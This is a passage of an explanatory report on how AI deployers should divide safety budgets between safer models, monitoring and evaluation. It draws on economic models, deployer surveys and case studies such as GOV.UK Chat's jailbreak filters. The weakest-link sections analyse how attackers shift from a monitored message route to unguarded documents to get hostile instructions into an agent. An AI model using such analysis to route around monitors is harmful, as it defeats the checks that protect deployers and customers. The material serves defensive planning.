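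Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration. In their model, discovery corresponds to evaluation, and repair corresponds to both the monitoring that detects an attack and the people who end it. The model leaves out the choice of AI model, so it covers only part of the retailer's problem.

How much a company gains from finding an attack depends on how many other attacks the repair also blocks. Suppose an agent is vulnerable to 1,000 attacks in ten families of 100, and the company tests one attack at random each time. Blocking all of them takes about 7,500 tests on average if each repair blocks only the attack just found, but about 29 if each repair blocks the whole family. Removing one of the agent's permissions is more likely to block a whole family than filtering out one wording.

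Both figures are based on the assumption that repairs last, but a later update can undo a repair. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing set of past attacks and harmless requests, and checking before every update that the system still blocks the attacks and allows the harmless requests.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* gives a more extreme answer for a budget split between detection and prevention. In its model, detection reduces harm that a company can reverse, but it also pushes attackers towards harm that is irreversible and that detection can't reach. Above a certain level of attacker capability, every dollar should go to prevention. That level is

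b × e^(2B)/(2 + δ)

where b is the reversible harm without detection, B is the budget, and δ measures how strongly detection diverts attackers. With b and δ both equal to 1, the level is about 2.5 for a budget of 1 and 18 for a budget of 2, so a richer defender has more reason to pay for some detection.

The result applies to alerts that arrive after irreversible harm, and it follows from assumptions about diversion that nobody has measured. It is not an argument against the retailer's monitor. In the model, a hard limit that blocks a transaction counts as prevention, and a monitor that stops a refund before the money leaves does the same job.

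### Dividing the work with the model provider

The provider also spends on safety, which affects how much its customers need to spend. In Tsoy's model, a provider trains a model and then negotiates fees with several competing companies, which can add safety training of their own. Each company has a target level of safety and pays for whatever the provider leaves undone. If the target is 100, the company adds 70 when the provider supplies 30, and 40 when the provider supplies 60. More effort by the provider replaces some of its customers' spending but never lowers the total level of safety.

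Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because its fees capture only part of the benefit. All its customers could gain by paying it to invest more, but this doesn't happen when they negotiate separately. The provider invests more under fixed subscription fees than under fees per token. But competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

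Safety rules that apply only to a provider's customers could make the provider do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this for a provider that builds a model and a specialist company that adapts it. Suppose each unit of safety earns $2, which the two companies share equally, and each company's cost in dollars is the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, for a total of 1. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to ensure that total safety reaches 0.9. The provider can add nothing, because the specialist still makes a small profit by supplying all 0.9 units itself. The provider's profit rises from $0.75 to $0.90, and total safety falls by a tenth.

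Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both parties can avoid this. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the customers doesn't reduce anyone's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs and bargaining that Laufer and colleagues assume. Liability could have a similar effect to regulation, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party that wouldn't bear any of a loss will invest too little in preventing it.

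Both theoretical models assume that the provider's and customer's contributions to safety add together, as contributions of training data do. A monitor instead removes a fraction of the failures that remain, so the retailer can't use either model to work out how to split its budget. A single retailer is also too small to change what the provider does, so it can take the safety of each AI model on sale as given and divide its budget accordingly. A very large customer could negotiate for a safer AI model.

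## How do deployers say they spend?

No public record shows how any deployer divides its money between a safer model, monitoring and evaluation. In surveys, companies report what they spend on AI in total, which safety tools they use and what they plan to buy. A few organisations have described how they chose a model or what they test, but not what the work cost.

### Budgets for AI and its security

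The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses will spend $176.8 billion on deploying AI in 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) summarises the firm's survey of about 400 American decision-makers. Of each additional dollar they spent on AI, 55 cents was new money, 22 cents came from software budgets, and the rest came from labour and other budgets. These figures don't show how much of the money paid for safety.

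The average company in the survey spent about 2.5 times as much on AI as it had planned, and the median company about 1.2 times as much. In Choi's model, security spending should grow in proportion to deployment, so if the extra money paid for more use, a safety budget set at the start of the year would have been too small by the end.

DNSFilter, which sells web-filtering software, came closest to asking about marginal spending. In its survey, 40.3% of companies said their next security dollar would go to AI security and governance, ahead of cloud security at 25.5%, according to Pogorelec's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026). About three-quarters had a larger cybersecurity budget than a year earlier. But that category could include monitoring, testing or staff training. The survey was also mainly about AI tools that employees use without approval,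 which is a different problem from a faulty customer-service agent.

Other surveys measure whether companies have any AI governance at all. Bacudo's *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (2026) reports a conference organiser's survey of 185 people who lead business transformation projects, which found that 46% of their organisations had an AI governance policy and 27% had neither a policy nor plans for one. IANS's *India’s enterprise AI investment surges 119 pc but governance lags* (2026) covers a report in which only 22% of Indian companies had processes for testing, auditing and risk assessment, although their AI investment had more than doubled in a year. The Indian figure is more informative, because a company can write a policy without spending anything on protection.

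AI budgets will probably keep growing. Madrona's *Enterprise AI Report* (2026) found that 74% of surveyed companies plan to increase theirs within a year and that 45% have set aside money specifically for AI. Both figures describe planned spending, and neither separates safety from other AI spending.

### Do companies buy monitoring before evaluation?

The most detailed figures on tools come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey with 1,340 responses. LangChain sells software for building, monitoring and testing agents. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and 49% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people.

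Some 89% of respondents had "observability" software, which records what an agent does, but only 52.4% tested their agents on prepared cases. LangChain concludes that evaluation lags behind observability. The gap looks smaller after counting "online" evaluations, which score an agent's answers during real use.

| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some record of what the agent does | 89% | 94% |
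| Detailed record of each step | 62% | 71.5% |
| Evaluation during real use | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation of any kind | 29.5% | 22.8% |

About 70% of all respondents do some evaluation, as do 77% of those with agents in production. More companies keep records than run tests, but the survey doesn't cover which they bought first or how much they spent on each.

HFS Research and the cloud company Rackspace surveyed 502 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. The most common complaint, at 55%, was poor oversight of autonomous AI after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps*. This seems to contradict LangChain's survey, but the findings could both be true, because a company can record everything its agent does without giving anyone the job of intervening. The samples also differ, since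 half of LangChain's respondents worked at small companies. Rackspace runs AI systems for customers, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.

The best study of working agents is the university-led *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or on trial. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five had built their own test sets.

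Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checks and 52% used a language model as a judge. Some of these human checks would count as monitoring in the loss equation. At one company, for example, engineers approve an agent's suggestions before anyone carries them out. This review stops failures during use, so it raises c, although Pan and colleagues classify it as evaluation. A survey that asked companies how they divide their budgets between monitoring and evaluation would also have difficulty classifying such checks.

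### How companies choose models

Companies that build AI products most often cite reliability and accuracy as their criteria for choosing a model, followed by cost, according to the investment firm ICONIQ's survey, *2026 State of AI*. The 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed test the most powerful models available to them and choose the one that does best on their task. Seventeen use closed models. The teams say that a model costs little to run compared with the salaries of the doctors or engineers whose work it supports, so they see little reason to economise.

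In Menlo's 2024 report, quoted by Willison (2024), companies that had switched models gave security and safety as a reason in 46% of cases, only slightly more often than price (44%) or performance (42%). The report also found that Anthropic had gained the most customers. *Executive Summary*, a digest of AI surveys, points out that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

The newer surveys don't list safety as a separate criterion, and safety overlaps with reliability. An airline chatbot that invents a refund policy, for example, is both inaccurate and harmful. But a model that answers ordinary questions accurately may still follow hidden instructions. Pan and colleagues' interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security. In their survey, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as the biggest challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Larger companies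 may worry more about security. Among LangChain's respondents at companies with at least 2,000 employees, 24.9% called security a barrier to launching agents, second only to quality.

Many companies also use several models. ICONIQ reports an average of 3.1 providers per company, up from 2.8 six months earlier. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* finds the same trend in data from its customers' systems, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues runs old models alongside new ones because upgrades can break its agents. With each additional model, a company has another failure rate and another catch rate to measure.

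### Accounts from named deployers

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by Britain's Government Digital Service, gives an unusually full account of a chatbot that answers questions about public services. The agency evaluates each change with automated tests and expert reviews of conversations. While the chatbot is in use, software flags possible problems for people to review. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers them, and another checks the answer before the user sees it.

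GOV.UK Chat originally used OpenAI's technology and now runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Its product manager, Sam Dub, wrote in a comment under the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable time. Dub didn't mention resistance to attack.

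In two pilots, users asked about 26,500 questions, 508 of which were attempts to make the chatbot produce something inappropriate or harmful. That is about one question in 52, so a public chatbot may face far more hazards than the one per thousand conversations assumed for the retailer. The filters stopped all 508. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts their true success rate below about 0.6%. This rate corresponds to p × (1 − c), so it doesn't separate the model's protection from the filters'. The Digital Service also doesn't explain how it counted attempts, and the total would exclude any that nobody noticed.

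The filters cost money and slow down answers, which take 10.7 seconds on average. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. The team could show each answer while the model is still generating it, but would have to redesign some of the filters to do so.

GOV.UK Chat also had help that few deployers could get. A minister told Parliament that the AI Security Institute and Anthropic had worked with the team on its filters and on simulated attacks (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

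Three organisations in Singapore took part in a pilot that paired 17 deployers with specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, ran the pilot and describes the results in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

Changi General Hospital tested a system that summarises medical reports and recommends when patients should return for check-ups. The testers first compared its recommendations with a medical expert's. They then checked separately whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the standard medical guideline. These separate checks help testers find which step caused a wrong recommendation.

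When Changi Airport tested a public chatbot, one firm created imaginary customers and used people and language models to write unusual questions for them to ask, while another firm generated thousands of attacks. The airport chose its tests based on what mattered most to it and its customers. The bank Standard Chartered, working with the consultancy PwC, instead started from a long list of AI risks and rated how relevant each was to its system. The AI Verify Foundation considers the airport's approach faster and the bank's more reassuring when a company has to satisfy regulators.

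These tests were small. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work, according to the AI Verify Foundation. At the analyst's wage assumed earlier, $59.40 an hour, that work would cost about $3,000 to $6,000, similar to the retailer's 100 tests. Tests on this scale could settle the choice between the retailer's plans but couldn't rule out a rare disaster. The pilot required every participant to test, so it doesn't show how much these organisations would have tested on their own.

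### Comparing practice with the theory

Judging by Choi's model, limiting what an agent can do may be worth more than adding defences. Companies seem to do this. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some agents can only read data, and at one company the agent has the same access rights as the employee using it. Such limits may be the most important safety measure in use, yet they don't fit any of the three budget headings. Their main drawback is that the agent does less work, and that loss is unlikely to appear in any budget.

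In theory, a test is worth paying for only if its result can change a decision. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products mostly on other companies' models. Many teams collected test results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model. Such results can still help a company decide whether to launch, but they are much less useful for deciding what to fix. This is a reason to test each step separately, as the Singapore hospital did.

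There is little evidence on whether companies spend more on safety after an incident. *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* (Kelly, 2026) attributes a surge in governance and security investment to wider use of AI. *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the Digital Service strengthened its filters after seeing test results. In DNSFilter's survey, 20.1% of respondents said that an unapproved AI tool had caused a security incident, but the published figures don't show whether those companies then spent more than others. Answering the question would require comparing the same companies' budgets before and after an incident.

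None of these organisations reports a marginal return either. GOV.UK Chat comes closest, with accuracy that rose from 76% to 90%. But the Government Digital Service credits both its own data scientists and improvements in the underlying models, without saying how much each contributed or cost. The HFS survey covers returns only for whole AI programmes, and just 33% of respondents said their main programme had met its business case.

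### How far to trust the surveys

Many survey sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they ask about. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. That figure would include respondents who had seen this happen only once in years of work. In the HFS survey, sponsored by Rackspace, 73% said they would pay extra for a managed service that took responsibility for governance. Rackspace wants to sell them that service, and their answers did not commit them to buying it.

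Respondents may also not know what their companies do. Only 0.5% of DNSFilter's respondents said that employees used more than ten AI tools for work, but when DNSFilter examined its customers' internet traffic, 15.2% of organisations connected to more than ten AI vendors. Different definitions could explain part of this thirtyfold difference, because an employee can connect to a vendor by opening its chatbot once, without using it regularly for work.

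Independent studies have weaknesses too. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all companies. The field has also changed since they finished collecting data in November 2025.

### Why companies might spend this way

Record-keeping is more common than testing, and the best-supported explanation is that it is easier to buy. A company can install recording software and have results the same day, whereas a test needs realistic cases and experts to judge the answers. In the Singapore pilot, 13 of the 17 participants had trouble finding suitable test data. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft in which manual testing took 76.6% of teams' effort and only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their systems. A small retailer would probably find testing difficult too.

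Missing data better explains why nobody reports returns. Paul Wallett of the South African IT company BUI says few of its customers know who is using AI, what data it can reach or what it costs (ITWeb, 2026). Slater-Robins explains in *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (2026) that safety costs are especially hard to add up because the IT, security, legal, risk and data departments each pay for part of the work. Even total AI spending can be hard to control. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need at least several business days to pause their AI use if it went over budget.

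Regulation probably explains differences between industries better than the general pattern. Most of LangChain's respondents work in technology, and the EU's monitoring duties for deployers have not yet begun. In British finance, regulation seems to encourage checks before launch. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) identifies cautious risk departments and traditional model validation as causes of delay. These delays could affect many deployers, since about a third of AI uses at British financial firms in 2024 involved third parties, according to the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

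Companies may also have good reasons to test later, when they have records of real use to build tests from. Pan and colleagues interviewed several teams that work this way. Errors also do less damage when agents serve employees, as just over half of the agents in their survey do. LangChain found that companies with agents in production evaluate more, which fits this explanation, but companies that test well may instead be more likely to reach production.

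Outsiders can't tell whether a company is waiting for better evidence or neglecting the problem. Waiting can also be expensive. David Menninger, an analyst at the research firm ISG, told Slater-Robins that adding governance to systems already in use has been the biggest governance cost at many companies. Starting with records makes sense for an internal assistant whose mistakes employees can correct, but less sense for an agent that can delete a customer database, because the first recorded failure could do more damage than the company can bear.

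## When does theory say to fix the weakest link first?

A company that starts with records and adds protection later must still decide where to add it. Common security advice is to fix the weakest link first. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, quotes a textbook version of the reasoning, the Principle of Easiest Penetration, which holds that an intruder will use any available way in. Whether the advice is right depends on how the protections combine and whether an attacker is choosing where to strike.

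### Minimum, sum and maximum

Economists first studied the weakest link as a problem of shared work. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways in which people's separate efforts can produce a benefit for all of them. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these with a city's walls. In the total effort case, the city's defence depends on the sum of the builders' work on one wall. In the weakest link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, because attackers climb over there. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and its defence depends only on the highest.

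Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, apply the rules to computer security and add a "weakest target" rule, in which the attacker strikes only the least protected party. Each party chooses a level of protection, e, between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Level of protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Average of all the e's | Speed of a download that comes from many computers at once |
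| Weakest link | Lowest e | One weak password lets an intruder into a whole network |
| Best shot | Highest e | A document stays available while one computer still has a copy |
| Weakest target | 0 for the least protected party, 1 for the others | A spammer takes over whichever computers are easiest |

Backups follow the best-shot rule. PocketOS got its data back because one set of backups survived.

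In Varian's model, where each party pays for its own protection, the party with the most to gain per dollar provides all the protection under total effort, and the others free-ride. Under weakest link, the party with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from exceeding it. Adding more parties with varying costs therefore makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. Grossklags and colleagues show that cooperation becomes fragile in large groups. If each of 100 parties has a 1% chance of dropping its protection, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and the rest may then do better to spend their money on backups.

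Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated about 5,000 companies facing 50 ransomware groups. The companies were better off when each had to invest at least 2% of its resources in security every round than when each chose what was best for itself. Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. But the result concerns coordination between companies, and a retailer can coordinate its own chat and document filters without a law.

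### When one company owns every link

A deployer that controls every part of its system has no reason to free-ride, because it gets the full benefit of any protection it buys. Suppose ten departments each expect to lose $50,000 to attacks, and fully protecting one department costs $10,000. Under the total-effort rule, that protection cuts each department's expected loss by a tenth, or $5,000. No department would spend $10,000 to save itself $5,000, but a company that owns all ten would, because it saves $50,000 in total. The free-rider problem can return if the company lets each department set its own safety budget.

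What remains for a single owner is the question of where to put the effort. Varian's answer differs between the rules. If V is the value of a working system and P(x) is the probability that it works after x units of effort, the best level of effort satisfies

total effort: P′(x) × V = cost of a unit from the cheapest source

weakest link: P′(x) × V = cost of a unit on every part, added together

When safety depends on total effort, the owner buys everything from the cheapest source, but when it depends on the weakest link, the owner has to raise every part equally, so each step costs more. Suppose one team charges $60,000 per unit of effort, another charges $90,000, and x units reduce a $1,000,000 expected loss to $1,000,000/(1 + x).

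| | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the next unit | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Best spending | $185,000, all on the cheaper team | $237,000, on both teams |
| Remaining expected loss | $245,000 | $387,000 |

In this case, an owner whose system is only as safe as its weakest part spends more than one whose safety depends on total effort, but still ends up less safe. Varian proves that the best level of reliability is always lower under weakest link than under total effort.

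Under the weakest-target rule, a single owner may do best to deliberately leave one part weak. Grossklags and colleagues find that a planner in charge of the whole network would often leave one computer unprotected as a decoy, limit the damage an attack on it could do, and protect the others only slightly more. A retailer could try this with a decoy chatbot that has no access to real customer data. It would work only if attackers stopped at the decoy, which is an assumption of the model.

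### A monitor on one of two routes

Suppose half of the retailer's 1,000 hazards arrive in customers' messages and half in documents that the agent reads. The model fails in 10% of each, so each route produces 50 failures. The retailer buys the monitor for $250,000, but it covers only the messages, where it stops 40 of the 50 failures.

The monitor cuts failures from 100 to 60 if the hazards are random. But if they all come from attackers who can switch routes freely, it provides no benefit, because the attackers move to the documents and still succeed 100 times.

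| Failures a year | No monitor | Monitor on messages | Monitor on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hazards | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Attackers who switch routes | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Suppose covering the documents costs another $250,000. Each half of the protection saves $400,000 against random hazards, so the retailer can judge each purchase separately. Against attackers who switch, the first half saves nothing and the second saves $800,000. Both halves together are worth buying, but a manager who approves one item at a time would reject the first and never consider the second.

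Most deployers face some hazards from attackers who can switch and some from other sources. If attackers who can switch account for a fraction *a* of the hazards, the message monitor saves $400,000 × (1 − *a*), so it pays for itself as long as *a* is below 37.5%.

Bier and Abhichandani (2012) write in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems* that an adaptable adversary turns risk management into a game theory problem, in which the defender has to plan for the attacker's best reply. With accidents, the retailer can simply spend where the next dollar removes the most loss.

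For accidents, the route to fix first may not be the weakest one. Suppose 900 hazards a year arrive in messages, and the model fails on 5% of them, while 100 arrive in documents, and it fails on 15%. Documents are the weaker route, but they produce 15 failures a year and messages produce 45. If the retailer can add a filter that halves the failure rate on one route, it would prevent 22.5 failures a year on messages or 7.5 on documents.

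If all 1,000 hazards came from attackers who could switch routes, the attackers would always use the documents and would succeed 150 times. The document filter would prevent 75 of those failures, and the message filter would prevent none. The retailer should keep improving the document route until its failure rate falls to 5%. After that, it has to improve both routes together, because attackers would return to the messages if it improved only the document route.

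### Several layers on one route

The advice doesn't carry over to layers that guard the same route, because an attack has to get past all of them. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers n independent layers, each of which fails with probability q. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − qⁿ)^N

With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. Adding two more such layers reduces that chance to 1%.

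Lohn gives every layer the same failure rate because this is the worst case for a given average. Two layers that each fail half the time let through 25% of attacks, but two with failure rates of 10% and 90% have the same average and let through only 9%. A company therefore has no reason to make its weak layer as good as its strong one. Cutting the weak layer's failure rate by one percentage point lowers the 9% to 8.9%, while the same cut to the strong layer's rate lowers it to 8.1%. That cut may cost more on the strong layer, which is why the equal-proportion rule compares proportional cuts per dollar.

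The steps inside a monitor are different, because the monitor catches a problem only if every step succeeds. In the earlier example, flagging (80%), recognition (90%) and acting in time (50%) gave a catch rate of 36%. Improving acting in time by ten percentage points would raise the catch rate to 43%, while the same improvement in recognition would raise it only to 40%. If the improvements cost the same, the retailer should start with the weakest step, even for accidents.

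Attackers who learn from failed attempts need far fewer of them. Suppose a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. Lohn calculates the average number of failed attempts before every layer falls as

n × (1 − q)/q

The three layers that each fail 10% of the time withstand 27 failed attempts on average. Each layer now adds to the number of attempts instead of multiplying it, so the result resembles total effort more than weakest link. Unequal layers still do better. Two layers that each fail 2% of the time withstand an average of 98 failed attempts, while a pair with rates of 1% and 3% withstands 131.

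The extra attempts protect the company only if it notices some of them. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. When it detects an attacker, it removes them and repairs every broken layer. The chance that any attacker gets through every layer is below 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts per layer or the detection rate lowers that chance to about one in 100 million. A deployer would struggle to find 15 independent layers, but it may be able to improve its detection rate.

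### What attackers can afford

Strict weakest-link reasoning implies that almost every security measure is worthless on its own, because closing all but one route is no better than closing none. Herley considers this absurd for most internet users, who neglect many precautions yet rarely come to harm. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them 1,000 to one. Attackers who want money must also earn more on average than their attacks cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into cash.

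These costs affect what the retailer's message monitor is worth. Suppose a successful attack earns $200 and 10% of attempts succeed, so each attempt earns $20 on average. The monitor reduces this to $4 for messages. If an attempt costs $5 on either route, attackers now lose money on messages but still make $15 on documents, so they switch. If an attempt through a document instead costs $25, because the attacker first has to buy something and return it, neither route is profitable and the attacks stop. The model still fails most on documents, but the retailer doesn't need to fix that to stop attackers who want money.

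Varian reaches a similar conclusion about a contest between one attacker and one defender. The attacker gives up if the cost of defence relative to the defender's stake is lower than the cost of attack relative to the attacker's stake. The defender then needs only enough protection to keep the attack unprofitable.

Attackers who target thousands of companies at once may not look for each company's weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that they face a sum-of-effort defence, since a mass attack has to be profitable across all its targets. The name of someone's dog may occasionally open their bank account, but collecting a million such names would cost far more than they are worth. Similarly, a retailer with unguarded documents may escape a mass attack because most other retailers guard theirs.

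Finding the few good targets is also hard. In Herley's example, only one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker therefore has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest.

AI could make this protection less dependable. Worms and other automated attacks usually repeat one technique, so a target that withstands one attempt withstands them all. Lohn considers AI attackers that could work at the same scale while varying each attempt. An attacker with cheap agents could also study each retailer separately, and the weakest-link model would then describe more companies.

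### When the company doesn't know its weakest link

So far the retailer has known how easy each route is to attack, but in practice the weak point may be something nobody has checked for years. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) mentions old, poorly protected systems that organisations still depend on and that a skilled attacker can use to enter a network.

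The iterated weakest link model (Böhme and Moore, 2010) accounts for this uncertainty. In the model, a company has an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% per round. It faces 25 threats, each with its own defence, and ranks them by how much it expects each attack to cost the attacker. The cheapest attack has an expected cost of $15,000, and the expected cost rises by $1,000 with each attack after that, up to $39,000. The true costs differ from these estimates by a random amount, whose typical size is σ. The ranking is correct if σ is 0, but if σ is 1, neighbouring threats can be in the wrong order, so the fourth attack on the list may cost less than the third.

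The rounds work as in Böhme and Félegyházi's version, but without penetration tests. In each round, the attacker strikes the cheapest open threat, and the company can then block it. The attacker knows the true costs and attacks only when that is profitable. Each successful attack costs the company $25,000.

Böhme and Moore compare this with a company that has only one chance to invest.

| Uncertainty, σ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
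|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to invest** | | | | |
| Best number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Repeated chances** | | | | |
| Best number of defences at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

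The first column shows how many of its weakest links the company has to fix. If the attacker gains the $25,000 that the company loses, the 11 cheapest attacks, which cost between $15,000 and $25,000, are worth making. If the company blocked only the cheapest, the attacker would spend $16,000 instead of $15,000, and the company would still lose $25,000. The company should either block all 11 or, if that costs more than the loss it would prevent, block none.

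If the company has only one chance to buy defences and is slightly uncertain which threats are cheapest for the attacker, it buys a twelfth defence in case it has misjudged their order. If it is very uncertain, it buys none, because even a dozen defences might miss the cheapest threat and the attacker would get in anyway.

A company that can invest again does better to block the threats it is fairly sure are cheap to exploit and wait for the attacker to reveal the others. At σ = 1, it starts with nine defences instead of 12 and suffers more attacks, but its return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. The published returns imply that it spends about $3,200 less per round on protection and loses about $900 more to attacks.

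Böhme and Moore conclude that some successful attacks are a side effect of sensible spending rather than a sign of incompetence. Their argument depends only on uncertainty, so it applies even to a company that bears all its own losses. The company should wait less if a defence has a large upfront cost that it can't recover. With moderate uncertainty, such costs raise the number of defences it should start with.

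A deployer can follow this strategy only if it notices attacks and can tell which route each one used. If the retailer's agent leaks a customer's address and nobody finds out, or if the logs don't show whether the instruction came from a message or a document, the retailer suffers the harm without learning which route to defend. So detailed records are more valuable to a company that plans to wait.

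### When waiting costs too much

Each attack in the model costs $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset's value. At σ = 1, the company that waits suffers an attack in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. If its plans and the attacker's gain stayed the same, the additional attacks would cost the company more than it saves on protection once each attack cost more than about $87,000.

Waiting makes even less sense when one attack could ruin the company, because it might not survive to use what it learned. A leak of the whole customer database could bankrupt the retailer, so it should restrict the agent's access to records before launch, even if it thinks attackers are more likely to try something else first. It can take more risk with small refunds, because it can learn from a few losses which checks it needs.

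A company may also wait too long because others bear part of the loss from the attacks it learns from. Suppose each attack costs the company $25,000 and its customers another $75,000. Waiting still saves the company money, but the total damage of $100,000 per attack is above the $87,000 limit, so the additional attacks cost more overall than the company saves. Böhme and Moore leave losses to others out of their model but acknowledge that public policy may have to correct for them even when a company's decision to wait is rational.

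## Does the evidence support weakest-link reasoning?

A company can't learn from theory whether its attackers look for gaps, or how many of them move elsewhere when it closes one. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary computer security and bank cards, where insurers, governments and banks have counted losses for years, and much less of it is about AI.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a company makes four equal purchases of protection, which together cut its yearly risk of a breach by 40%. The table shows the risk that remains after each purchase, with the starting risk set at 100.

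| Purchases made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict weakest link | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Total effort | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Layered defence | 100 | 88 | 77 | 68 | 60 |

If safety depends strictly on the weakest link, attackers use whatever gap remains, so the first three purchases don't reduce risk. If it depends on total effort, each purchase removes the same amount of risk. If defences are layered, each purchase removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, in this case 12%.

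Total effort and layered defence never differ by more than three points in this example, so telling them apart would take a very large study. A strict weakest-link pattern should be easier to spot, because a half-protected company would suffer as many breaches as an unprotected one.

### Partial coverage and insurance claims

The insurance broker Marsh comes close to this test by asking thousands of organisations which protections they use and comparing their answers with insurance claims. One protection is endpoint detection and response, software that watches laptops and workstations for signs of an attack. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of machines covered was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Full coverage would then leave 66% of the original risk if each 10% is a share of the remaining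 risk, or 60% if it is a share of the original risk. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that companies with full coverage had the best results.

On either reading, partial coverage is associated with fewer breaches. This is consistent with attackers who send malicious files to many people and compromise whichever machines they can, but not with a strict weakest-link model.

But a weakest-link pattern can appear even when nobody searches for the gap. Suppose employees open malicious files on random machines, and protected machines always stop them while unprotected ones never do. If employees open one such file every ten years on average, protecting half the machines cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 9.5% to 4.9%. If they open ten a year, the same protection cuts it only from almost 100% to 99.3%. The expected number of breaches halves in both cases, so protecting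 half the machines is still worthwhile if each breach does a little damage, but when employees open such files often, it is worth much less if the first breach does most of the damage.

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, an earlier study by Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, gives the clearest sign of a weakest link. It uses American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each protection, the study divides the likelihood of a claim among companies without the protection by the likelihood among companies with it. A ratio above 1 means that companies with the protection were less likely to have a claim. The table gives the ratios for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone.

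| Where the company requires it | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All remote access to the network | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

Companies that required multi-factor authentication for all three kinds of login were about 31% less likely to have a claim. Marsh McLennan presents this as support for defence in depth, but it looks more like a weakest-link pattern, because different logins are often separate routes into a network and an attacker who fails at one can try another.

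The ratios below 1 are a reason for caution, because a second login check is unlikely to cause breaches. Companies that protect administrator accounts probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more attractive targets, and differences like these could also have produced the 1.44.

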